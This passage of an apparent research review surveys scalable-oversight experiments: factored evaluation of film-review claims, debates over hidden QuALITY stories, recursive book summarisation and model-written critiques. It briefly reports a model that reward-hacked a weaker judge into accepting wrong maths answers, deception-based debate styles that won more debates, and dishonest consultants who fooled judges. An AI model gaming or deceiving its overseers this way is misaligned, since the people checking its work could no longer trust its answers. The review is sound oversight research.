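The perfect precision at depth 0 comes from only two accepted claims. Without evidence, judges were guessing, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right. Rejecting every claim would give an accuracy of 0.51, because slightly more than half were false. The method got seven more trees right than this baseline at depth 1 and nine more at depth 2.

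Even these gains are probably overstated, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Other settings at depth 2 did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy was 0.59 and precision was 0.60. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55. It would be fairer to choose the settings on one set of reviews and score them on another, but that would take more than 49 trees.

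The best settings at depth 2 were also unusually strict. The 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest estimate, so the whole claim could fail if one person gave any step much less than 23%. An average tree had about 32 judgments, any one of which could cause this. Some steps had more judges than others, which made them more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the argument.

### Why the comparison says little about splitting

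The improvement from depth 0 to depth 1 shows that evidence helps, but at depth 1 one judge still sees the whole argument. Only the comparison between depths 1 and 2 shows whether dividing the argument among judges also helps. Accuracy at those two depths differs by about two trees, and Ought says its results don't show whether that difference is significant.

Depth 2 also had an advantage unrelated to splitting, because judges of the main claim could see more text. At depth 1, a judge saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttals. At depth 2, a judge of the main claim could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, although some of the extra text was standard wording. Anyone repeating the experiment should give every judge the same amount of text.

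Ought employees wrote both the claims and the supporting arguments, and had instructions to choose claims that suited trees of depth 2, so these were not a random sample of claims about films. Some judges also saw several steps from the same tree, so they may have known more than they were meant to. Ought tried to avoid this when assigning work, and removed judgments when participants said they had seen too much.

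### The "high-school activists"

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the judges had accepted and twelve true claims that they had rejected. (The precision of 0.60 for the same settings implies eight false acceptances, so one of the figures may contain a slip.)

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two real quotes from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Anyone who sees only these quotes could reasonably imagine teenagers, but the reviewer was mocking adults in their twenties for being immature.

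Several details in the review made this clear, including that one of the activists was a college graduate. But these details were spread across the text, and the second expert could quote only 200 characters in rebuttal, while a whole review could be about 5,000 characters long. Ought describes the general problem as one where a short quote can make a false claim seem more than 60% likely, even though the same quote read with the full review makes it seem less than 10% likely.

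The judges' answer was reasonable given what they saw, so cleverer judges might have made the same mistake. Ought suggested letting the second expert write a rebuttal as a claim, such as "The activists are adults", with its own quotes and possible rebuttals. That would let the expert combine scattered details, but it would add another branch for judges to check.

In another false claim, the error was in how the subclaims were combined. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its controversial reception and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. None of them established that the reviewer was excited about the political statement, and the excitement was in fact about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert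 had no quote to show it.

Six of the twelve rejected true claims had a different problem. Their evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit in a small tree. For example, a reviewer might recommend a film by describing its scenes with obvious enjoyment, without saying that it is good. The whole paragraph shows what the reviewer thinks, but a judge who reads only one sentence would learn very little.

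### Telling apart the people, the texts and the splitting

These experiments measure how well people can answer a question about a text when each person sees only part of it. They share a limitation with other tests that hide a text, which is that most participants could probably have understood the whole text. The texts were ordinary journalism and school reading passages, much shorter than the stories in QuALITY.

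Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* describes a plan to widen the gap between judge and expert by giving the experts whole books, then Google, and eventually specialist knowledge that a judge could not pick up quickly. But Ought ended the experiments in late 2019 and began building Elicit, at first a tool for making forecasts. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still called factored cognition and factored evaluation "yet unproven approaches". Stuhlmüller later described Elicit as a continuation of the earlier work, with language models doing the small tasks people had done.

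In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), the computer engineer Wei Dai wrote that the experiments "do not seem very conclusive" and asked what had happened to the follow-ups. His description is fair, because the failures had several causes that the experiments' designs could not separate.

Some of the problems came from the participants. The Mosaic groups were rushed, and the album-review judges had no good strategy. In the film experiment, judges gave very different estimates for the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimates were above 50% for most steps, including those with false claims. The experts' mistakes also contributed substantially to eight of the twelve wrongly rejected claims. Practice and clearer instructions could reduce all of these problems.

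The texts caused other difficulties, because irony is hard to recognise in a short quote and opinions about art can be vague enough for careful readers to disagree about them. Ought thought that the truth of the main claim was unclear in five of the wrong rejections, and that three of the wrongly accepted claims were not necessarily false. Asking a few more people to read each review and check the claim would have caught some of these problem claims before the experiment began.

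The problems that matter most for decomposed oversight came from splitting the questions. Working through a tree took far longer than reading the text, and details that made sense together misled people who saw them separately. Vaniver (2019), writing on the forum LessWrong, expected both difficulties. Some tasks involve more information than people can pass in short messages, and people on separate branches may repeat each other's work because they can't communicate. Vaniver's example is designing a car, where what you learn about one part often makes you go back and change another.

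Shared notes would help with this, but Vaniver points out that they weaken a safeguard. If every message passes through the tree, an overseer can see what information each person used. With shared notes, someone on one branch could influence the others in ways that are harder to trace.

A new experiment could separate these causes by giving the same claims to three groups of judges. One group would read the whole review, another would see the complete claim tree, and each judge in the third would see a single step. If people who read the whole review disagree with the answer key, the problem lies in the claim or the text. If they do well but people with the complete tree do badly, the quotes and subclaims leave out something important. Only a further drop in the third group would show that isolating the judges makes them less accurate.

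In July 2018, Ought had in mind a similar comparison between isolated participants and one person who does all the splitting, but it did not report one for any of the three experiments. Using language models as some of the judges would make the comparison much cheaper now. Separate model calls share no memory, so information about the rest of the tree can't carry over from one call to another. The experimenter would need new reviews because Ebert's may be in the models' training data.

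## Reading questions debated before a judge who cannot see the text

Ought's film-review judges each saw one step of an argument. In this section's experiments, one judge reads a whole debate but sees only the parts of the text that the debaters quote. All the main experiments use the QuALITY question set.

### The QuALITY questions

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted *QuALITY* to have questions that people could not answer by skimming. They chose 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free library of older books. Two writers read each text and wrote ten four-choice questions apiece. The writers earned bonuses for hard questions, and most had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching.

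Each question then went through two checks:

1. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and 5 more seconds to answer.
2. Three or five others read the whole text without a time limit. They answered the question, said whether it was clear and how much of the text it depended on, and picked the most tempting wrong answer, known as the best distractor.

Pang and colleagues kept a question if a majority agreed on the answer and most of the untimed readers found it clear. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed. The hard subset is the 3,360 questions that most of the timed readers got wrong. When new readers answered with the full text and voted in groups of three, they got 97.0% of the easy questions right and 89.1% of the hard ones.

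"Hard" here mainly means that the answer is hard to find quickly. In the hard subset, readers judged that a question needed a third of the text or more in only 26% of their ratings. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long texts, reports that extracting a few paragraphs is enough to answer most QuALITY questions. A debater who finds the right paragraph can therefore simply show it to the judge.

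### How a debate runs

The later experiments are variations on the procedure that Michael and colleagues used:

1. Two debaters read the story. One has to defend the right answer and the other the best distractor. The judge sees only the question and the two answers, and says how likely each one is.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. A statement can have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotes. The software highlights quotes that match the story word for word, so the judge knows that they are real.
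3. The judge revises the probabilities and can comment or ask questions.
4. The debaters reply. The judge sees neither reply until both are finished, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write.
5. The exchange continues until the judge stops it. The judge's final probabilities are the verdict.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge gives the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requests. A judge who requests two extra rounds and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores log₂(0.9) − 0.1 ≈ −0.25. A judge who ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer after the same two rounds scores log₂(0.1) − 0.1 ≈ −3.42, and one who answers 50% at the start scores −1. The judge therefore does best by reporting honest probabilities and stopping when another round is unlikely to help. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability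 the judge gives that debater's answer.

### Two experiments that found no benefit

The first tests on QuALITY gave judges limited access to the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story. For some questions, workers saw only the story. For others, they also saw short quotes that writers had picked to support each answer, or those quotes and a written argument for each answer.

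In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled most of Pang and colleagues' timed readers and had been picked by most of the untimed readers as the best distractor. On these questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotes and 71.7% with quotes and arguments. The quotes seemed to help, but adding arguments did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

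One possible explanation was that neither side responded to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counter-arguments. It also raised the time limit to five minutes and used the 16 judges who had done best in a trial. Judges saw the quotes in every condition. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and counter-arguments, but the difference was not significant.

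One question was what an alien ship's main concern is. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the distractor was delivering them to bounty hunters. The debater defending the distractor accurately quoted the ship's worry that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, but claimed that this is typical of bounty hunters and wrongly concluded that the masters were bounty hunters. The opposing debater replied by quoting the ship's explanation that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

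The arguments for wrong answers were good. The researchers rated them 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.5 for right answers. If both sides sound about equally convincing, reading the arguments does little to help a judge pick the right answer.

### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. They used only hard questions about science fiction stories and left out any question that needed just a sentence or two of context. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. They also ran sessions with GPT-4 as the expert and people as judges. The table gives the judges' accuracy and the number of sessions.

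| Expert | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154) | 74% (96) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87) | 80% (76) |

Judges started at close to 50% accuracy, and Michael and colleagues estimate that a reader with the whole story would score about 92.5%. Debates between people therefore closed about 80% of that gap. Debate's advantage over consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the two conditions were not perfectly matched, because the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates.

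With GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of what they quoted was repetition. GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled the judge 40% of the time.

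The judges' scores are less impressive than their accuracy. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, so in those three they would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start. Extra rounds lowered their scores somewhat, and confident mistakes lowered them much more. Even when judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

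In 46% of the human debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In a third, the judge had ended the debate too early. Michael and colleagues think that stronger debaters and better-trained judges would make fewer of these mistakes. They also point out that their dishonest debaters may have missed winning strategies.

### Debates between models

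*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results from model debaters. Its strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A program marked each quote as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones.

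People made 953 judgments in the final test, which used 47 questions. The table compares their accuracy with that of model judges.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Whole story | 92.5% | 89% (from Pang and colleagues) |

Forty-seven questions is a small sample, but model judges also did better with debate than with consultancy on a set of 400. Human judges' confidence was also informative. In debates where they could not ask questions, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

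Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. This is probably because selecting for persuasive arguments helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer, but helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong one.

### Debaters trained against themselves

Picking the best of 16 arguments leaves the model itself unchanged. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate:

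1. The model learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates by people and by GPT-4.
2. It then debated copies of itself. At each of one side's turns, it wrote two versions of the speech, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. A judge model read the finished debates. Its confidence in that side showed which version had worked better, and the debater learned to prefer such speeches.

The debater never learned which answer was right. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on human judgments from the two earlier studies. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had completed only the first step of training. Training consultants the same way brought no clear improvement.

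Arnesen and colleagues also added two baselines between consultancy and debate, which show where the advantage comes from.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speeches for one answer, which is wrong half the time | 68% |
| Speeches for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Speeches for both answers together, written independently | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

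Seven of the nine points come from the judge hearing both sides. Letting the debaters answer each other adds at most two points, and one-round debates did just as well as two-round debates. Refutation seems to have helped very little here, although Irving and colleagues had expected it to be the main reason debate works.

In 2025, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues returned to hidden-text debates in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, using models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They improved the debaters' instructions instead of training the models. They started with 35 sets of instructions in seven families, such as appeals to reason, authority or emotion. In each of 20 generations, models debated using the current sets, the researchers usually dropped the less successful half, and a model wrote variations on the rest.

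Instructions that won more debates also made judges more accurate (r = 0.89), as Khan and colleagues had found. This evidence is weak because it comes from the smallest model and ten questions. The comparison also seems to include a family of deliberately inept instructions, which would strengthen the correlation. In a run with 100 questions, instructions based on deception overtook those based on reason in the last two generations, so the most honest style was not always the best at winning debates.

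That study mainly compared rewarding persuasion with rewarding accuracy, so it did not repeat the comparison of debate with consultancy. Anyone repeating that comparison with a current model as judge should first test the judge with only the question and the answers, because the stories are free online and probably in its training data. Khan and colleagues' judge scored 48% on this test, which suggests it had not memorized the stories, but a newer model might have.

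### Why the early and later results differ

Michael and colleagues give three likely reasons why they found a benefit when Parrish and colleagues did not. In the Michael study, debates could always go on for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure. The judges could also ask questions, and they could not look at the story.

Later experiments count against the first two reasons. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and model judges did best after one or two rounds. Arnesen and colleagues also found no gain from a second round. The most likely cause is therefore that the judge could not see the story.

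Hiding the story gives judges more room to improve. In the study by Parrish and colleagues, judges could skim the story and see selected quotes, so they were already right about 74% of the time. Judges who see only the question and two answers start near 50% accuracy.

In the 2022 experiments, judges saw quotes with and without arguments, so only the arguments were being tested. In the later experiments, the debate supplied both the quotes and the arguments, so the results reflect their combined effect. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since quotes may help judges a great deal and arguments very little.

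### What verified quotes do

Khan and colleagues tested this directly by running debates with only quotes, only arguments, or both. The model judge was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with both, and much more accurate still with quotes alone. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy because it helped the debater who was defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues still used both in their main experiment because such debates are more natural for people to read and closer to how people use models.

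Other results fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues' stronger debaters used more verified quotes. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters quoted 96% more words by the end of training, while their consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant.

Quoting more text doesn't by itself help judges reach the right answer. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants quoted slightly more text per round than human debaters, but judges were less accurate with consultants. A consultant defending the wrong answer can quote many real passages and leave out the one that matters. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

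The quote tool works because it easily settles whether a passage is in the story. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a scene that makes the wrong answer true, and a judge who had never seen the story could not tell. With the tool, the debaters can still argue about what a quoted passage means.

However, a quote cannot show that something is missing from the story. In the alien ship example, one argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The judge has to reason that an opponent with the whole story would have quoted any mention of them. This inference depends on having a second debater, so a quote tool alone can't support it. Michael and colleagues suspect that this is why human debaters needed fewer quotes than consultants.

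An experimenter can measure how much the arguments add by giving a second group of judges only the quotes from the debate. If this group does as well as the judges who read the full debate, the benefit came from the debaters finding the evidence.

Equivalents to the quote tool are hard to find outside reading tasks. A story determines what happens in it, so a real quote is true unless a character is lying or mistaken. A debater can quote a scientific paper just as exactly, but the paper may be wrong, and other papers may contradict it.

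Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters in other fields could use evidence other than quotes, such as simulators in mathematics and experiments in physics. Programming tests are the most similar to quotes, because both sides can run the same test and see the same result. An experiment can take months, and the two sides may then disagree about what it showed.

A debater may be right and still have no evidence that a judge could check. For example, Khan and colleagues mention facts that a model has absorbed in training and cannot trace to a source. Michael and colleagues point to the intuition of an experienced specialist, which may rest on thousands of cases and have no short justification.

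### Missing information and missing ability

These experiments measure whether a judge can make up for missing information by using evidence that others have selected. The usual objection is that the results reveal little about a supervisor who has all the evidence but can't follow it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding information from a judge doesn't reduce the judge's ability to reason.

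*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows that being unable to see the text is a different handicap from being a weaker model. Model judges looked for errors in answers based on a source text, and a frontier model that could not see the source did worse than a mid-tier model that could. The errors contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer, so better reasoning about the answer alone could not reveal them. In some other cases, a judge had the source but still seemed unable to use a text of that length.

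The researchers who ran the debates largely accept the objection. Khan and colleagues say that access to information is the only difference between the strong and weak sides in their setup. Arnesen and colleagues say that a gap in information may not be the best stand-in for a gap in reasoning ability.

Michael and colleagues partly defend hiding the story from the judge. An AI system may know far more than anyone could read during a debate, and a hidden story imitates this because it is much too long to quote in full. Judges of human debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average, so they weren't just piecing the text back together.

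This is a good defense for questions that depend on a few facts in a large body of material, such as what a company's records show about one decision. It is much weaker for a long proof or a subtle flaw in the design of an experiment, where the judge may read the mistake and not recognise it.

Tests that hide nothing from the judge come closer to this second problem, and their results are mixed. Elasky and colleagues found a benefit in three of five model pairings. Carro and colleagues found a benefit for people, but not reliably for weaker models.

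Kenton, Janzer and colleagues moved from judging finished debates to training with them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Their model solved maths problems and earned rewards from a weaker judge, which could see the whole problem and solution. Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its own accuracy fell during training. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

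This is better evidence that debate can help with a gap in ability than any QuALITY result. The gap was modest, though, since the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. The critics also had to be limited to 150 words. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit in early runs, the critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

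## Summaries of whole books

A judge can read a whole QuALITY story, but few people would read a whole novel to judge one summary of it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) uses novels to test whether people can train a model on a task that takes too long to check as a whole. The method resembles iterated amplification, except that people give the feedback instead of a hand-written program.

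### From passages to one summary

Language models read text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. Wu and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the model could never read a whole book. They worked around this as follows:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, where possible at chapter or paragraph breaks.
2. The model summarises each passage. It also receives summaries of earlier passages, as many as fit, so that it can follow the story.
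3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises them together.
4. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries, and so on until one summary is left.

Each summary is a node in the tree. The table shows the number of nodes for a book of 120,000 tokens (about 90,000 words), with ten summaries joined at the first merge.

| Level | What the model summarises | Summaries | Longest allowed |
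|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 600 tokens of the book | 200 | 128 tokens |
| First merge | 10 leaf summaries | 20 | 192 tokens |
| Second merge | Up to 8 summaries | 3 | 384 tokens |
| Top | 3 summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

That makes 224 summaries on four levels, and the last one has fewer than 300 words. A book five times as long would need only one more level, with 1,000 leaf summaries followed by 100, 13, 2 and 1 on the levels above.

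### Judging one node

To train the model, Wu and colleagues picked nodes from these trees and gave them to paid labelers. Some labelers wrote summaries, which the model learned to imitate. Others compared two of the model's summaries, and a second model learned to predict their choices. Its predictions served as the reward for further training. The same summarising model handled every level of the tree.

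A labeler could do this without reading the book. The labeler read about 450 words of the story at a leaf and would read three summaries, totaling fewer than 900 words, at the top of the example tree.

Wu and colleagues instructed labelers to compare a summary only with the text the model had received. If a leaf summary names the wrong murderer, a labeler should therefore prefer a final summary that repeats the mistake. The researchers would have liked labelers to consult the book when something looked wrong, but this would have complicated the task, and the models could not have read the extra text.

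The method saved a lot of labeling time. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average and summarising it took another hour, together more than 50 times as long as one task in the tree. Wu and colleagues estimate that labelers could have summarised at most 2,000 books in the time needed for 100,000 of these tasks.

The tree saves labelers time during training only because they label a sample of the nodes. At a leaf, reading the passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries took 1.5. At that rate, checking all 200 leaves of one book would take over 13 hours, about as long as reading the book, so the tree would not save time on a full check of one summary.

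### What people who had read the books thought

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

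The whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level of the tree. Labelers could be fairly satisfied with each step and still dislike the final summary, because it contained the mistakes from every level.

Models trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that joins them, did about as well on whole books as models trained on the whole tree. Adding more labels from the full tree made the largest model worse, for reasons Wu and colleagues could not determine. The experiment is good evidence that feedback on small pieces can carry over to a whole book, but much weaker evidence that the model learned anything from people's judgments near the top of the tree.

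On BookSum, a dataset of books with reference summaries, the best model scored 43.2 on a measure of word overlap with the references, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier system that wrote its own sentences. On NarrativeQA, a separate model answered questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries. It scored 21.6 on a similar measure, compared with 32.0 for the best system that used the full text.

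The largest GPT-3 model did about as well on NarrativeQA as the best systems, even when it was given neither the text nor a summary. It had evidently learned about the books in training, so a question set like this can only be used to test what a summary contains if the model answering the questions doesn't know the book.

### Details that matter only later

The summaries often read like lists of events. Labelers reported that the model mixed up characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

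Some mistakes occurred because the model lacked context at the leaves. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage".

Summaries of earlier passages can help with some of these cases, but not with anything the author reveals later. Suppose a housekeeper in chapter 2 of a detective novel mentions that the hall clock has stopped, and in chapter 30 the detective uses that fact to break an alibi. The model has fewer than 100 words to summarise the passage in chapter 2. The clock seems trivial there, and the labelers' instructions penalised trivial details, so a careful labeler would prefer a summary that leaves it out. The summary of chapter 30 may mention the clock, but nobody working higher in the tree could confirm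 that it had stopped.

A theme can disappear in the same way. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Ought's experiment had a similar problem with film reviews in which the critic's opinion was spread across a whole paragraph.

For 100 NarrativeQA questions, Wu and colleagues repeated the question at every node of the summarization tree. They judged that 29 of the final outputs answered the question correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The sample is small, but it suggests that a tree built around a specific question loses less of the relevant information than one built for a general summary.

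Another remedy is to pass parts of the original text up the tree. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, gave the model key sentences from the book alongside the summaries at each merge. When they checked the summaries of one novel by hand, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for ordinary merging. With the sentences instead of the summaries, only 48.8% were correct. The method still has to choose sentences from each part separately, so it could also miss the stopped clock.

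### Models that point out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) left the text whole and trained a model to help the judge by writing critiques of summaries, such as "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries of short texts, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques to choose from.

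Labelers who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. Many of the extra flaws were minor, and most of the model's critiques pointed out something missing. A harder test used summaries that people had written to mislead, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of the labelers' critiques valid in both cases (73% alone and 71% with help), so labelers weren't just accepting everything the model suggested.

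These results are encouraging, but labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. They also had little handicap, since they had access to the whole text and the task took at most ten minutes. The model had learned from honest critiques and had no incentive to mislead labelers. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good summary might look just like a good critique of a bad one.

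A model may also be able to detect a flaw without being able to describe it. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries, then compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary was flawed. The second used its written critiques, with a person judging how serious each criticism was. Choosing by the model's estimates led to better summaries, which suggests that its critiques left out some of what it could detect.

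Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the gap between the models' ability to notice a flaw and their ability to state it did not shrink. On other tasks, critiques worked better than the model's estimates for addition and multiple-choice reading questions, but worse for a type of logic puzzle.

Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might recognise a labeler's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be bad. The gap on summaries may partly reflect such guesses rather than hidden knowledge of flaws. A judge who learned that a labeler's summaries tend to be bad would still not know what was wrong with a particular summary.

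### When the model can read the whole book

A book no longer has to be split into parts to be summarised. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which can take about a million tokens at once, enough for the nearly half a million words of *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

For 25 classics, one experiment compared summaries written from the full text with summaries written from memory. The judges preferred the full-text summaries on average, but they preferred the ones from memory for some books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The judges were the same two models, and they were asked which summary was more complete, so an invented event could have counted in a summary's favor.

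Splitting a book may still help a weaker model summarize it. Ou and Lapata found that Llama 3.1 70B's summaries of novels matched the facts in expert summaries better when the model merged partial summaries (42.2) than when it read the whole book at once (35.2). But the model could take only 128,000 tokens and the average book had 133,000, so it often missed part of the text when reading at once.

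A book summary written in one pass still needs checking, but it has no tree of intermediate summaries to show where each statement came from. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), the share of summary sentences faithful to a book-length text ranged from 15% to 67%, depending on the model and the kind of content.

*LongNovel* (2026) tested whether splitting the task helps a model check such summaries. Models had to say whether a summary covering up to 100,000 tokens of a novel contained errors, some of which the researchers had planted. In the split version, a program matched each short piece of the summary with the most similar part of the novel, and the summary passed only if every piece did. The table shows the average of each model's accuracy on sound summaries and its accuracy on flawed ones, so guessing would score 50%.

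| Checker | Length of text | Whole summary | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 64,000 tokens | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 100,000 tokens | 74% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64,000 tokens | 68% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 100,000 tokens | 67% | 50% |

The gains for GPT-5.2-chat are too small to mean much with 100 summaries at each length, but splitting the work clearly hurt DeepSeek-v3, probably because it gives the model more chances to be wrong. If the model wrongly rejects 3% of sound pieces, it will reject about 46% of sound summaries with 20 pieces. Splitting was least useful to the weaker checker, a bad sign for a method meant to help weak judges.

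### Recursive Language Models

Some inputs are still too long for any model to read at once, such as thousands of documents or a very large program. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split them. A program stores the text, and the model writes code to search it, cut it up, send pieces to other model calls and collect their answers. Unlike Wu and colleagues' fixed tree, this method allows a different split for every question.

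Zhang and colleagues used five sets of long texts. In the simplest, S-NIAH, a model has to find one phrase or number hidden in unrelated text, which recent models can do without help. The table gives GPT-5's scores on the other four.

| Question set | Task | GPT-5 alone | Stored text, no extra calls | Stored text and extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Combine facts from several of 1,000 documents | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
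| LongBench-v2 CodeQA | Answer multiple-choice questions about a large program | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| OOLONG | Classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Find the pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the first two sets, nearly all the gain came from storing the text where the model could search it. GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its context window. Sending pieces of the text to other model calls mattered much more on the two OOLONG sets, where the answer depends on almost every entry.

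More splitting did not always improve scores. Allowing calls to make further calls, up to three levels deep, raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs to 76.0 but lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG from 48.0 to 32.0. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other models and found that deeper levels led to redundant calls.

All of these results test solving. They measure whether the final answer was right, and no judge had to decide whether to believe it. OOLONG could be adapted to test checking, though. If two experts disagreed about how many entries belong to a category, a debate could narrow the dispute to a single entry, as with the prime numbers, and the judge would only have to classify that entry.

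### Scoring without one right answer

Book summaries can test whether a judge notices omissions, which a choice between two given answers rarely does. With a multiple-choice question, the judge knows what to look for, but someone judging a summary also has to decide which events matter and notice when one is missing. A summary of Obama's memoir would fail if it left out the presidency, even if every sentence in it were true.

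Book summaries are hard to grade because two good summaries of the same book can be quite different, so there is no answer key. Wu and colleagues needed people who had read each book, and even they agreed on which of two summaries was better only about 80% of the time. With two readers for each of 40 books, the reading alone would take about 960 hours. Checking a summary fact by fact is more precise, but Ou and Lapata cite a cost of $200 to $250 per book, not counting the time to read it.

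Automatic scoring is cheap, but different scores can rank the same methods differently. When Ou and Lapata replaced the partial summaries with passages the model had cited, one score for agreement with the book rose from 57.8 to 78.4, while the score for agreement with an expert's summary fell from 42.2 to 21.8. The new summaries stayed closer to the text but left out much of what the expert thought important.

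*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) tries to measure coverage with questions that range from a text's main points to its details. The questions make it easier to see what a summary leaves out, but a model writes them, so the score depends on which points that model selects as important.

Planting flaws in a summary, as Saunders and colleagues did, gives the experimenter an answer key with much less effort. It works best for mistakes that are easy to define, such as a wrong name or swapped cause and effect. A missing theme is harder to plant because careful readers may disagree about whether the summary needed it.

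## Multi-step factual questions and fact checking

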